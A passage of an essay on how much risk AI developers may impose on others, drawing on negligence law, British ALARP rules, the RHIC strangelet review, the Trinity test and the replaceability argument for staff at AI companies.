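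In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström makes three complaints about Bostrom's paper. First, it measures how long and how well people would live, but Häggström thinks most people would find it mad to be asked to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Second, it ignores future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers take seriously. Third, it leaves out consent, which Häggström thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

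Bostrom is open about leaving future people out of the analysis. In a preface to the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that judging which date would be best all things considered requires taking other important factors into account. He also denies that the analysis supports any particular policy. A critic in the LessWrong discussion expects people to quote the paper as a case for acceleration anyway.

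Counting future generations would not necessarily make the answer more cautious. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future reduces the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. Jones mentions a reason to distrust such results. His models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, while many people think extinction is worse.

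Häggström's most serious complaint is the lack of consent. A surgeon who is sure that an operation is in the patient's interest must still ask the patient, partly because the surgeon may be wrong about what risks the patient would accept. We would also want a second opinion if the surgeon stood to become extremely rich by operating before a rival did.

Even if the benefits are as large as Bostrom supposes, they do not justify every launch that a developer might prefer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. Bostrom thinks that one of the less problematic ways to pause is for the leading developer to spend some of its lead on extra precautions. Suppose that six months of such work would improve everyone else's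 prospects but let a rival catch up. A developer that skips the six months cannot defend itself by showing that people are better off than if it had never built the system, because they would have been better off still if it had waited. It would need a prerogative to justify giving them the worse prospects, and on the figures above, a prerogative covers only a minute risk to everyone.

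## The coal mine and the barge: how the law weighs a company's costs against other people's safety

Courts and regulators have long had to decide how much a company must spend to avoid hurting people. Some of their tests are close enough to Kagan's formula to compare with it. When a company saves money by leaving out a precaution, the saving is its gain, and the extra expected harm is the loss to others. Judges do not speak of multipliers, so the values of M below are an interpretation of their tests. The comparison also treats money as a measure of well-being, though it is only a rough one.

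### A barge with nobody on board

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with several others. The crew of a tug adjusted the lines, and the barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

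An appeal court had to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners Company, was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) made the answer depend on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happens (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L.

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He reasoned that in a crowded wartime harbour the company should have had somebody on board during working hours, so it had to bear part of the loss.

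Suppose a bargee costs $500 for the winter, and without one there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $100,000 of damage to other people's property. The expected damage is $1,000, so the company is negligent if it does not hire one. If the chance were only 0.2%, the expected damage would be $200 and the company could leave the barge unattended. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists usually compare a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent. A bargee who only reduced the chance from 1% to 0.7% would prevent $300 of expected damage, so the company could also leave the barge unattended in that case.

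In Kagan's terms, the company may leave out the precaution as long as

expected loss to others ≤ 1 × saving to the company.

So M is 1, and a dollar of the company's money counts as much as a dollar of damage to somebody else. Suppose an AI developer could spend another month testing a system, at a cost of $200 million in lost sales, and this would reduce the chance of a $5 trillion accident by one in 10,000. The extra month would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so the developer would be negligent to skip it. That would be true even if its lead over its rivals mattered more to it than the money the lead was worth.

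The same courts are far more lenient towards people who merely fail to help. In England and most American states, a passer-by with no special tie to a drowning stranger has no legal duty to save him, even if the rescuer would only get his shoes wet. People may therefore keep their savings while strangers die, but must count the danger to others at its full value when they want to do something dangerous. This combination resembles Scheffler's no-harm prerogative, although it demands much less of bystanders than Scheffler would.

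### A fall in a coal mine

Two years later, the English Court of Appeal heard a widow's claim against the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. Her husband, a miner, had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. According to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every such road. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this had not been "reasonably practicable".

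In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out the precaution only if it proves "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant by comparison. An owner whose props would cost slightly more than the harm they prevented would still have to install them.

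Parliament used the phrase "reasonably practicable" again in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which protects the public as well as employees. Engineers call the resulting standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's views for the pipeline industry, states the test as a formula. A measure is not worth taking if

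costs / benefits > DF,

where DF is the disproportion factor. The benefits are the expected harm to others that the measure would prevent, and the cost is what the company saves by omitting it. Rearranging, the company may omit the measure only if the loss to others is less than 1/DF times its own saving, so M is 1/DF.

No court has said how large DF should be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s. DF is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. These correspond to an M of a third, a half and a tenth.

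Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm to the public. A company may omit the measure under Hand's test, and also under a factor of 2, because $30 million is more than twice the benefit. Under a factor of 10, the company must pay for the measure, and would have to even if it cost $99 million.

An M below 1 is not a prerogative. Scheffler's agent may always do what is impartially best, whereas this company has to spend $30 million to save other people $10 million, even though, on those figures, this leaves the world worse off. One defence of an M below 1 is that the company usually estimates both figures and has an interest in overstating the cost and understating the danger. If the low M only corrects for this, the underlying M may still be 1. Another defence is that the company chose the activity and takes the profits, while the people nearby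 did neither, so it is fair to count their losses for more. Only the second defence justifies giving other people's safety extra weight for its own sake.

Guidance for inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), allows a company to count lost profit as a cost of a safety measure, for example when a power station has to shut down while engineers install new equipment. The company cannot count its inability to afford the measure, and ONR holds every operator to the same standard regardless of size. Under these rules, a developer could count the revenue it would lose during a delay, but it could not make a plea of commercial survival like the one considered earlier, asking for a lower standard on the grounds that the delay might ruin it.

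Besides requiring precautions, British regulators limit the total risk. They regard a risk of death to a member of the public as broadly acceptable at one in a million a year and unacceptable above one in 10,000. A risk can be unacceptable even when the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation then considers shutting the plant down. If a project had a 1% chance of killing everyone within a year, each person's risk would be 100 times the upper limit.

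### Whether the factor should go

Britain may soon abandon the gross disproportion test. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, written for the government, recommended replacing it with a test of what is "proportionate" to the risk. The taskforce found the case law inconsistent and quoted Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge who had called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". It also thought companies and inspectors had become too cautious. The designers of one reactor, for instance, added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

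In March 2026, the UK government promised to define proportionality in secondary legislation, after a consultation to make sure the change would not reduce protection for workers and the public. In September, the Centre for British Progress found that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, according to *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

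If "proportionate" means that a precaution's cost should not exceed its benefit, the reform would raise M to 1. The taskforce says that in practice the factor already falls from 10 to 1 as a risk approaches the level regulators regard as broadly acceptable. Its proposal would not give a company's own interests extra weight.

The proposal would, however, let decision-makers consider whether a precaution might prevent "a desirable activity". The taskforce points out that delaying a reactor means burning more gas, which damages the climate and people's health. At present ONR believes it has no authority to weigh factors such as "keeping the lights on", and leaves them to ministers. An AI developer could similarly argue that too much caution would delay medical discoveries. Like the arguments of Jones and Bostrom, that is an impartial argument about benefits to the public. Under the present British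 arrangement, a government would judge it rather than the company.

### Carrying on and paying for the damage

A company that takes every precaution the law requires may still hurt people. Under a negligence rule, the victims then bear the loss. For some activities, courts instead apply strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless.

The classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), also involved a coal mine. A mill owner had contractors build a reservoir on his land, and the water burst through some disused shafts and flooded his neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay for the damage even though he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Few people engage in these activities, and they remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. A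 court could decide either way on AI, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced systems, but using them is now an everyday activity.

Strict liability affects whether a company continues a project, as well as how carefully it runs it. Suppose a project earns a company $30 million and, after all reasonable precautions, still causes $40 million of expected harm. Under a negligence rule the company keeps the $30 million and has no financial reason to stop, but under strict liability it expects to pay $40 million in damages, so it stops. Strict liability therefore leads a company that cares only about its profits to act as though M were 1, without anyone persuading it to be impartial.

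This works only if the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost other people $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected payment is $5 billion. It would therefore proceed for any gain above $5 billion, just as an agent with a multiplier of 200 would. In practice, bankruptcy gives the company a prerogative that no philosopher has defended for it. Insurance does not solve the problem, because no insurer could pay $100 trillion either.

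The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages (damages beyond what compensation requires). When a system causes a small accident that could have been catastrophic, the court would add a sum for the larger disaster the developer risked. If the expected cost of that disaster is $100 million, and there is a 1% chance of a small accident that reveals the danger, the court would have to add $10 billion whenever such an accident occurs. A large company might be able to pay that. But the proposal depends on a warning accident coming first, and no company could pay in advance the $800 trillion calculated earlier for a 1% risk to everyone. With risks of that size, the only effective legal protection is to stop the activity beforehand, as regulators can with an unsafe reactor.

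### The Pinto memo

Many people know a story in which a company did this kind of arithmetic and behaved monstrously. According to the story, Ford knew in the 1970s that the fuel tank of its small car, the Pinto, could catch fire in a rear-end crash, but left the tank as it was after calculating that paying the victims would cost less than an $11 repair to each car. MacCoun repeats a version of this story in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, where he says Ford rejected the $11 change on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis.

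The memo exists, but it concerned rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end crashes in the Pinto, according to WardsAuto's summary of the legal scholar Gary Schwartz's 1991 findings. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who were considering a stricter rule on fuel leaks, and it did not cover what the company might have to pay in court. It put a price on human life because the regulators did. Overlawyered, a legal blog, also reports Schwartz's conclusion that the usual beliefs about the "smoking gun" memo are false.

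The calculation compared the $137 million cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles with the benefit of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and some damage to vehicles. With each death valued at $200,000, the benefit came to $49.5 million. A company could leave out the change under Hand's formula or a British factor of 2. A factor of 3 would require the change, because three times the benefit is $148.5 million.

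In the legend, Ford counts deaths only as legal bills, so a victim whose family never sued would cost it nothing. The actual memo compared the cost of the change with the losses to society, whoever paid for them. That comparison is roughly impartial, though the value it used for a life was low by later standards. This doesn't show that the Pinto was safe. In 1978 Ford recalled 1.5 million of the cars to modify their fuel systems.

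### How jurors react

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The economist W. Kip Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's explicit comparison of the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this reaction on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered an accident caused by a car's design. In some versions, the company had not analysed the risk beforehand. In the rest, it had done so and concluded that a safety improvement was not worth the cost, though the kind of analysis varied. Participants were more likely to award punitive damages against a company that had done an analysis, even a sound one of the kind government agencies use. They also imposed larger penalties when the company had placed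 a higher value on life.

The last result is hard to explain as an objection to selfishness. A company that values its customers' lives more highly gives its own costs less relative weight, so jurors who cared about the weighting should have treated it more leniently. Perhaps seeing a large figure for the value of a life led them to think in large figures. They may also have objected to any comparison of lives with money, or thought that knowingly leaving a danger in place was worse than never looking for it. If any of these explanations is right, their answers do not support one value of M over another.

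Viscusi (2002), a later article in *Punitive Damages*, reports that awards varied with how the company's lawyers presented the analysis. In a second experiment, mock jurors received model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards but were unwilling or unable to follow them. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, which compares jurors with state judges, suggests that training or experience helps. The judges were less inclined to expect zero risk. The jurors made their worst errors in cases with a low probability of a very large loss, which are the cases that matter most for advanced AI.

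Viscusi treats departures from efficient awards as mistakes, which assumes that Hand's way of weighing costs is correct. Someone who thinks companies should give strangers' lives more weight than their own money might consider some of those answers good judgement. His participants also answered individually, whereas real jurors deliberate. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes related work by Reid Hastie and Viscusi, who argued that juries set punitive damages badly because accidents look more predictable in hindsight. Even so, the experiments suggest a bad incentive, because if juries punish a developer for having estimated the danger, its lawyers may advise it not to make the estimate. British safety law, by contrast, requires employers with five or more staff to record the significant findings of their risk assessments.

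### Legal liability and moral permission

A developer might object that these cases settle who pays, which is a separate question from whether the act was permissible. Judges need rules they can apply to evidence, and they impose no liability for some serious wrongs, such as letting a stranger drown to save one's shoes. They also make some people pay who did nothing wrong, like the owner of the reservoir. A court's judgment therefore doesn't directly establish the moral value of M.

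The objection is strongest for strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm an activity causes without condemning the activity. By contrast, a finding of negligence condemns the defendant for taking less care than other people were entitled to expect. In Britain, failing to take reasonably practicable precautions is a crime. A developer could still argue that these standards are stricter than morality, but it would have to explain why it deserves more latitude than the barge owner or the Coal Board, whose work also mattered to them.

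Both standards also require somebody to estimate the risk. Asquith expected the mine owner to do so before any accident, and a court could examine the owner's reasoning afterwards. No court could do that after an accident that killed everyone, so if a project could cause one, somebody has to check the developer's estimate before the project goes ahead.

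## The collider at Brookhaven: an institution judging the risk of its own project

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was preparing to start a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light to recreate the matter that existed just after the Big Bang. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) traces the alarm to the physicist Frank Wilczek's attempt to reassure a reader of *Scientific American*, who had asked whether the machine might make a black hole. Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that it might conceivably make a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that could in theory convert whatever it touched into more of itself. He called a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story.

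John Marburger, the laboratory's director, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. They found no reason for delay, and the collider started in 2000. The laboratory belonged to the Department of Energy, which regulates its own research, so no outside regulator had to approve the collider. Two lawsuits against the project failed without any court considering whether the risk was acceptable.

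### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable at ordinary pressures, and even tiny lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest. A collision would have to produce such a lump. The lump would also need a negative charge, so that it would keep growing by attracting and absorbing the positively charged nuclei around it. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely. For example, a strangelet is cold and fragile, so making one in a hot collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Using a deliberately generous model, they put the chance of producing one typical dangerous strangelet during RHIC's lifetime at about 2 in 10³⁵.

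The reviewers also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. After allowing for strangelets that would break up before coming to rest, the reviewers calculated that the Moon had undergone the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, or one for every 100,000 on the Moon, so they put the chance of disaster at no more than about 1 in 100,000. If less energetic collisions are just as dangerous, as they believed, the limit falls to 1 in 50 billion. If only collisions between gold nuclei are counted, the Moon has had too few to provide any limit.

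Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the argument from the Moon. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, anything it produces flies onward fast and will probably break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually make those stars explode like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, so the danger from RHIC is at most about 1 in 500 million for each year it runs.

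Critics pointed out a gap in this argument too. A strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second could start growing inside the Earth, but one in space would decay long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought it highly contrived. They thought the same of the possibility that Dar and colleagues had raised against the evidence from the Moon.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

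The first version of the Brookhaven review gave weaker limits on the risk than the later one. One limit was 1 in 10,000, which the reviewers said still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure. Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion. He was a Cambridge physicist with financial support from CERN, the European laboratory where Dar and De Rújula worked.

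| Source of the limit | Main assumption | Highest chance of disaster over ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, Moon | Less energetic iron collisions are just as dangerous | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, Moon | Only RHIC's energy counts, but iron is as dangerous as gold | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, stars | Strangelets destroy stars fast enough for us to notice | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
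| Dar and colleagues, stars | Strangelets take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

These are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But if someone offers a limit as sufficient reassurance on its own, he thinks we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. He doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

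Both teams also misinterpreted their results. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At an annual risk of 1 in 500 million, however, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. Kent guesses that the Brookhaven team made a subtler mistake. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made thousands of dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the chance of disaster were only 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore weak evidence against risks of that size.

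Alvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His objection is more reasonable than it sounds, because his main limit is 500 times lower than the one in a million a year that British regulators broadly accept for an individual. Anyone who compares people's prospects one at a time, as Frick does, might see nothing to complain about. The danger looks serious only when we add up everyone's small risk, as we also do when we measure the loss to others under a prerogative with a multiplier.

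Kent proposes a far stricter limit, based on British policy on nuclear waste. That policy rejected any risk above one in a million a year of accidents that would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require the risk of extinction to be well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years at its present size, the loss would be ten million times greater still, and the limit would be 1 in 10²². Kent accepts that the value of future lives is controversial. Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven had considered a much easier test that would accept an artificial risk smaller than that of a lethal asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die naturally.

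Kent also objected to who made the decision. The acceptable risk depended on the personal standards of physicists whom the laboratory had chosen to consult. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew the word "comfortable" and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly based on the first version of their review, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003, the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version. Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anyone planned a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

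### What the experiment was for

Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, asked whether the collider was worth any risk at all. In passages quoted by Johnson, he says that its purpose was "to quench scientific curiosity", which benefits physicists, and asks how it benefits anyone else. If nobody has a good answer, he argues, even a slight risk of global catastrophe is a compelling reason to stop paying for the research. Jones uses a value of $10 million per life, so 120 expected deaths would cost $1.2 billion, and experiments with that level of risk would have to bring society at least that much benefit. Kent is more sympathetic to basic research, because it has some chance of leading to discoveries that save many lives. But he points out that this is an argument for accepting a risk, whereas the laboratory had told the public that there was none worth considering.

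Posner also observed that all four reviewers either planned to take part in the RHIC programme or wanted its results for their own theoretical work. The physicists would have shared the danger, like Häggström's taxi driver, but Johnson argues that this is not enough to make their interests match the public's. He gives the example of the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck to watch re-entry when he should have been in his seat below, next to the escape hatch he was supposed to open for the crew in an emergency. Only Mullane got to enjoy the view, but the rest of the crew bore most of the added risk.

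### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a reviewer with no stake in the result can make a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

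Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. The paper by Dar and colleagues needs about 30 steps to reach its conclusion, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one step is wrong. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Nobody could have observed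 the Earth's destruction, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

Organisations can badly underestimate the chance of an ordinary mistake. According to Johnson, NASA estimated a 3 in a trillion chance that a software error would send its plutonium-powered Cassini probe into the Earth's atmosphere. Weeks after Cassini safely passed the Earth in 1999, NASA lost another spacecraft because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

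This argument makes Kent's limit almost impossible to meet, since no safety report is reliable enough to guarantee a risk below 1 in 10¹⁵. Ord and colleagues say it does not also forbid dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. For experiments that could plausibly destroy the world, they recommend independent safety arguments, so that if one fails the others still hold. They also suggest having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the project is dangerous.

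The Brookhaven physicists had more than one argument. The revised review says that their case never depended on the cosmic-ray limits, and that evading those limits with a strange assumption does not make a disaster any more likely. The reviewers write, "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?*, Marburger gives the simplest reply, that nature has produced collisions of comparable energy for billions of years without any sign of disaster. Kent agrees that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), written for CERN's larger collider, found that RHIC's data had strengthened the case against strangelets. The physicists were almost certainly right that the machine was safe, but their first report would have been just as reassuring about a risk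 of 1 in 10,000.

### Counting the preference twice

Brookhaven did not claim a prerogative. A project that endangers nobody does not need one, because there is no loss to others to weigh against it. Extra weight would not have helped much anyway. With an M of 5, a physicist for whom losing the collider would be as bad as dying could justify five expected deaths, far fewer than 120. An institution that wants to go ahead may therefore gain more from a low estimate of the risk than from a large multiplier.

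The two can also work together. Suppose that a project is worth 10 units to the institution that runs it and imposes an expected loss of 400 on other people. With an M of 5 the institution may impose a loss of no more than 50, so it should stop. But if its scientists want the project to continue and estimate the loss at 40, a tenth of the true figure, it will go ahead. The institution has in effect used a multiplier of

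M × (true risk ÷ estimated risk) = 5 × 10 = 50.

The institution has then favored its own project twice, in the weight it gives the project and in its estimate of the danger. If the estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, as in the example from Ord and colleagues, an institution with an M of 5 has an effective multiplier of 5,000. Even one that tries to be impartial, with an M of 1, has an effective multiplier of 1,000. The British disproportion factor of 10 would correct a tenfold underestimate but not a thousandfold one.

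People can misjudge a risk in this way without being dishonest. Ord and colleagues describe expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one hopes for, and note that protesters are open to it too. It can affect the result most when somebody has to choose among several incomplete models. Nobody has shown that it affected the RHIC review, and Wilczek himself had publicly raised the possibility of strangelets. But an institution with a strong interest in the answer cannot rule out bias by examining its own motives, so if it claims extra weight for its project, somebody else should estimate the risk.

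### From Trinity to GPT-4

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a similar question before the Trinity test in July 1945. Some had worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, but that it had turned out to be slightly less. With over two billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent could find no basis for the figure in the physicists' analysis, which he thinks more or less ruled the catastrophe out. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. If Buck's account is accurate, Compton both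 chose the limit and reported that the risk fell just below it.

Häggström compares the Trinity test with OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4 in 2023. The physicists ended their report on the atmosphere by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI concluded in its technical report that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that more research was needed to characterise such risks. Häggström says both projects went ahead anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, because their report dates from 1946, the year after the test, although the work behind it had begun earlier.

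The AI case resembles these two because the people who understand the technology best are often the ones who want to build it, and they assess a danger that falls mostly on others. A company also has revenue at stake, which is another reason to prefer a low estimate. But an AI developer has no natural record like the Moon's billions of years of survival to use as evidence, and no well-tested theory that predicts zero risk. Ord and colleagues recommend checking risk estimates against smaller and more common accidents. This may be possible for AI, because AI systems can fail in small ways first, whereas a strangelet would have given no such warning.

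The largest difference is in the size of the risks. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things go very badly with AI at 25%. His figure covers more than extinction, but even if only one in 25 of those bad outcomes killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be 1%, half a million times the main limit that Dar and colleagues gave for RHIC. The dispute over multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses therefore matters much less for AI, where people claim probabilities that *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls "very far from tiny".

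The possibility that an argument is flawed can raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, but it makes little difference to an estimate as large as 10%, where the error could lie in either direction. Self-assessment is still a problem because an AI developer usually decides about a single step, such as whether to release its next model, or whether a delay would make the world safer or only let a rival catch up. A company can say openly that AI might be catastrophic and still proceed because it judges that its own next step adds almost nothing to the danger.

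## The chemist and the weapons laboratory: what individual staff may weigh

A researcher at such a company can reason about her own job in the same way, because she adds only a little to the work of thousands of colleagues. Bernard Williams invented the standard example of this problem for his 1973 exchange with Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and no job. His wife supports the family, which is hard on her and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

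A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he also objected to how easily utilitarians reach it. They count George's opposition to the weapons only as distress he would have to put up with. Williams's complaint about integrity applies here, since George would have to drop a central conviction just because a keener chemist wants the job.

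A prerogative explains why George may refuse the job without implying that he must. Suppose accepting it would spare outsiders an expected loss of 20 units and make his wife and children 10 units better off. He would be 10 units worse off, because working on the weapons would hurt him more than the salary would help him. Impartially, he should accept, since the benefit to others is 30 units and his loss is only 10. With an M of 5, his loss counts as 50, which is more than 30, so he may refuse.

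George doesn't need the same prerogative to justify accepting the job, because on these figures accepting is impartially best. He would need it only if the older chemist were wrong and George's work made the world more dangerous. He would then be claiming extra weight for his income while giving up the conviction that a prerogative is best suited to protect.

People who work at AI companies have projects, families and careers of their own, so the doubts about whether an organisation can hold a prerogative do not apply to them. But they often defend their jobs with an impartial argument like the older chemist's, that the world is safer with them there. A researcher claims a prerogative only if she stays because she loves the work or needs the money, even though the world would be somewhat safer if she left.

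### If I don't, someone worse will

The older chemist is making what philosophers call the replaceability argument. If I refuse to do something harmful, someone else will do it with results at least as bad, so I may do it myself.

Even when it is true that someone else would have done the same harm, this may make an act less harmful without justifying it. Suppose the niece discovers that her cousin is going to poison their rich uncle tomorrow. If she shoots her uncle today, he loses only one day of life, but few people would say that she may do it and collect the inheritance. He still has a right that she not kill him. The argument is stronger for AI staff, who do not intend anyone's death and so break no restriction of the kind Nagel describes, which leaves less to object to if someone else would have created the same danger anyway.

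The facts are also uncertain. Let h be the expected harm if George takes the post, H the expected harm if his rival does, and p the chance that the rival gets it if George refuses. If nobody else would fill the post, George reduces the harm by accepting only if

h < p × H.

If h is 60 and H is 80, accepting the job reduces the harm only if p is above 75%. George's only evidence that it is comes from a man who is trying to recruit him. He would also have to work less energetically than his rival for years, without losing his job or growing used to the research. If he ends up just as productive as the rival, h rises to 80 and accepting no longer reduces the harm, even if the rival was certain to take the job.

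Estimating p is even harder at an AI company. A company that loses a researcher may hire one from a competitor, which then has a vacancy to fill. This continues until someone new enters the industry or a post stays empty. The replacement who matters is the person at the end of this chain, whom the first researcher will probably never meet.

The kind of work matters too. Someone who makes models more capable resembles George, and can claim to reduce the danger only if she works more slowly or carefully than her replacement would. A safety researcher helps more the better she does her job, provided that her work makes the systems safer and does not merely help the company release the next one sooner.

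### Joining Anthropic

The most detailed public defence of taking such a job is Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith, a philosopher, was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after about seven years to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster. He also believes no private company should be in a position to impose this risk.

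He does not think that medical and economic benefits currently justify building superintelligence. The only viable justifications, in his view, appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds that people can misuse this idea, as when they say that others will build it "and I want to be part of the action". Wanting to be part of the action is a personal motive that the replaceability argument does not support.

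Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, because he feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without it. He notes that this comparison should account for what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. But he would not necessarily refuse to work for a company that did more harm than good. As a first approximation, he says, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, but her own work may push in a better direction. Helping to design a model's character could be an example.

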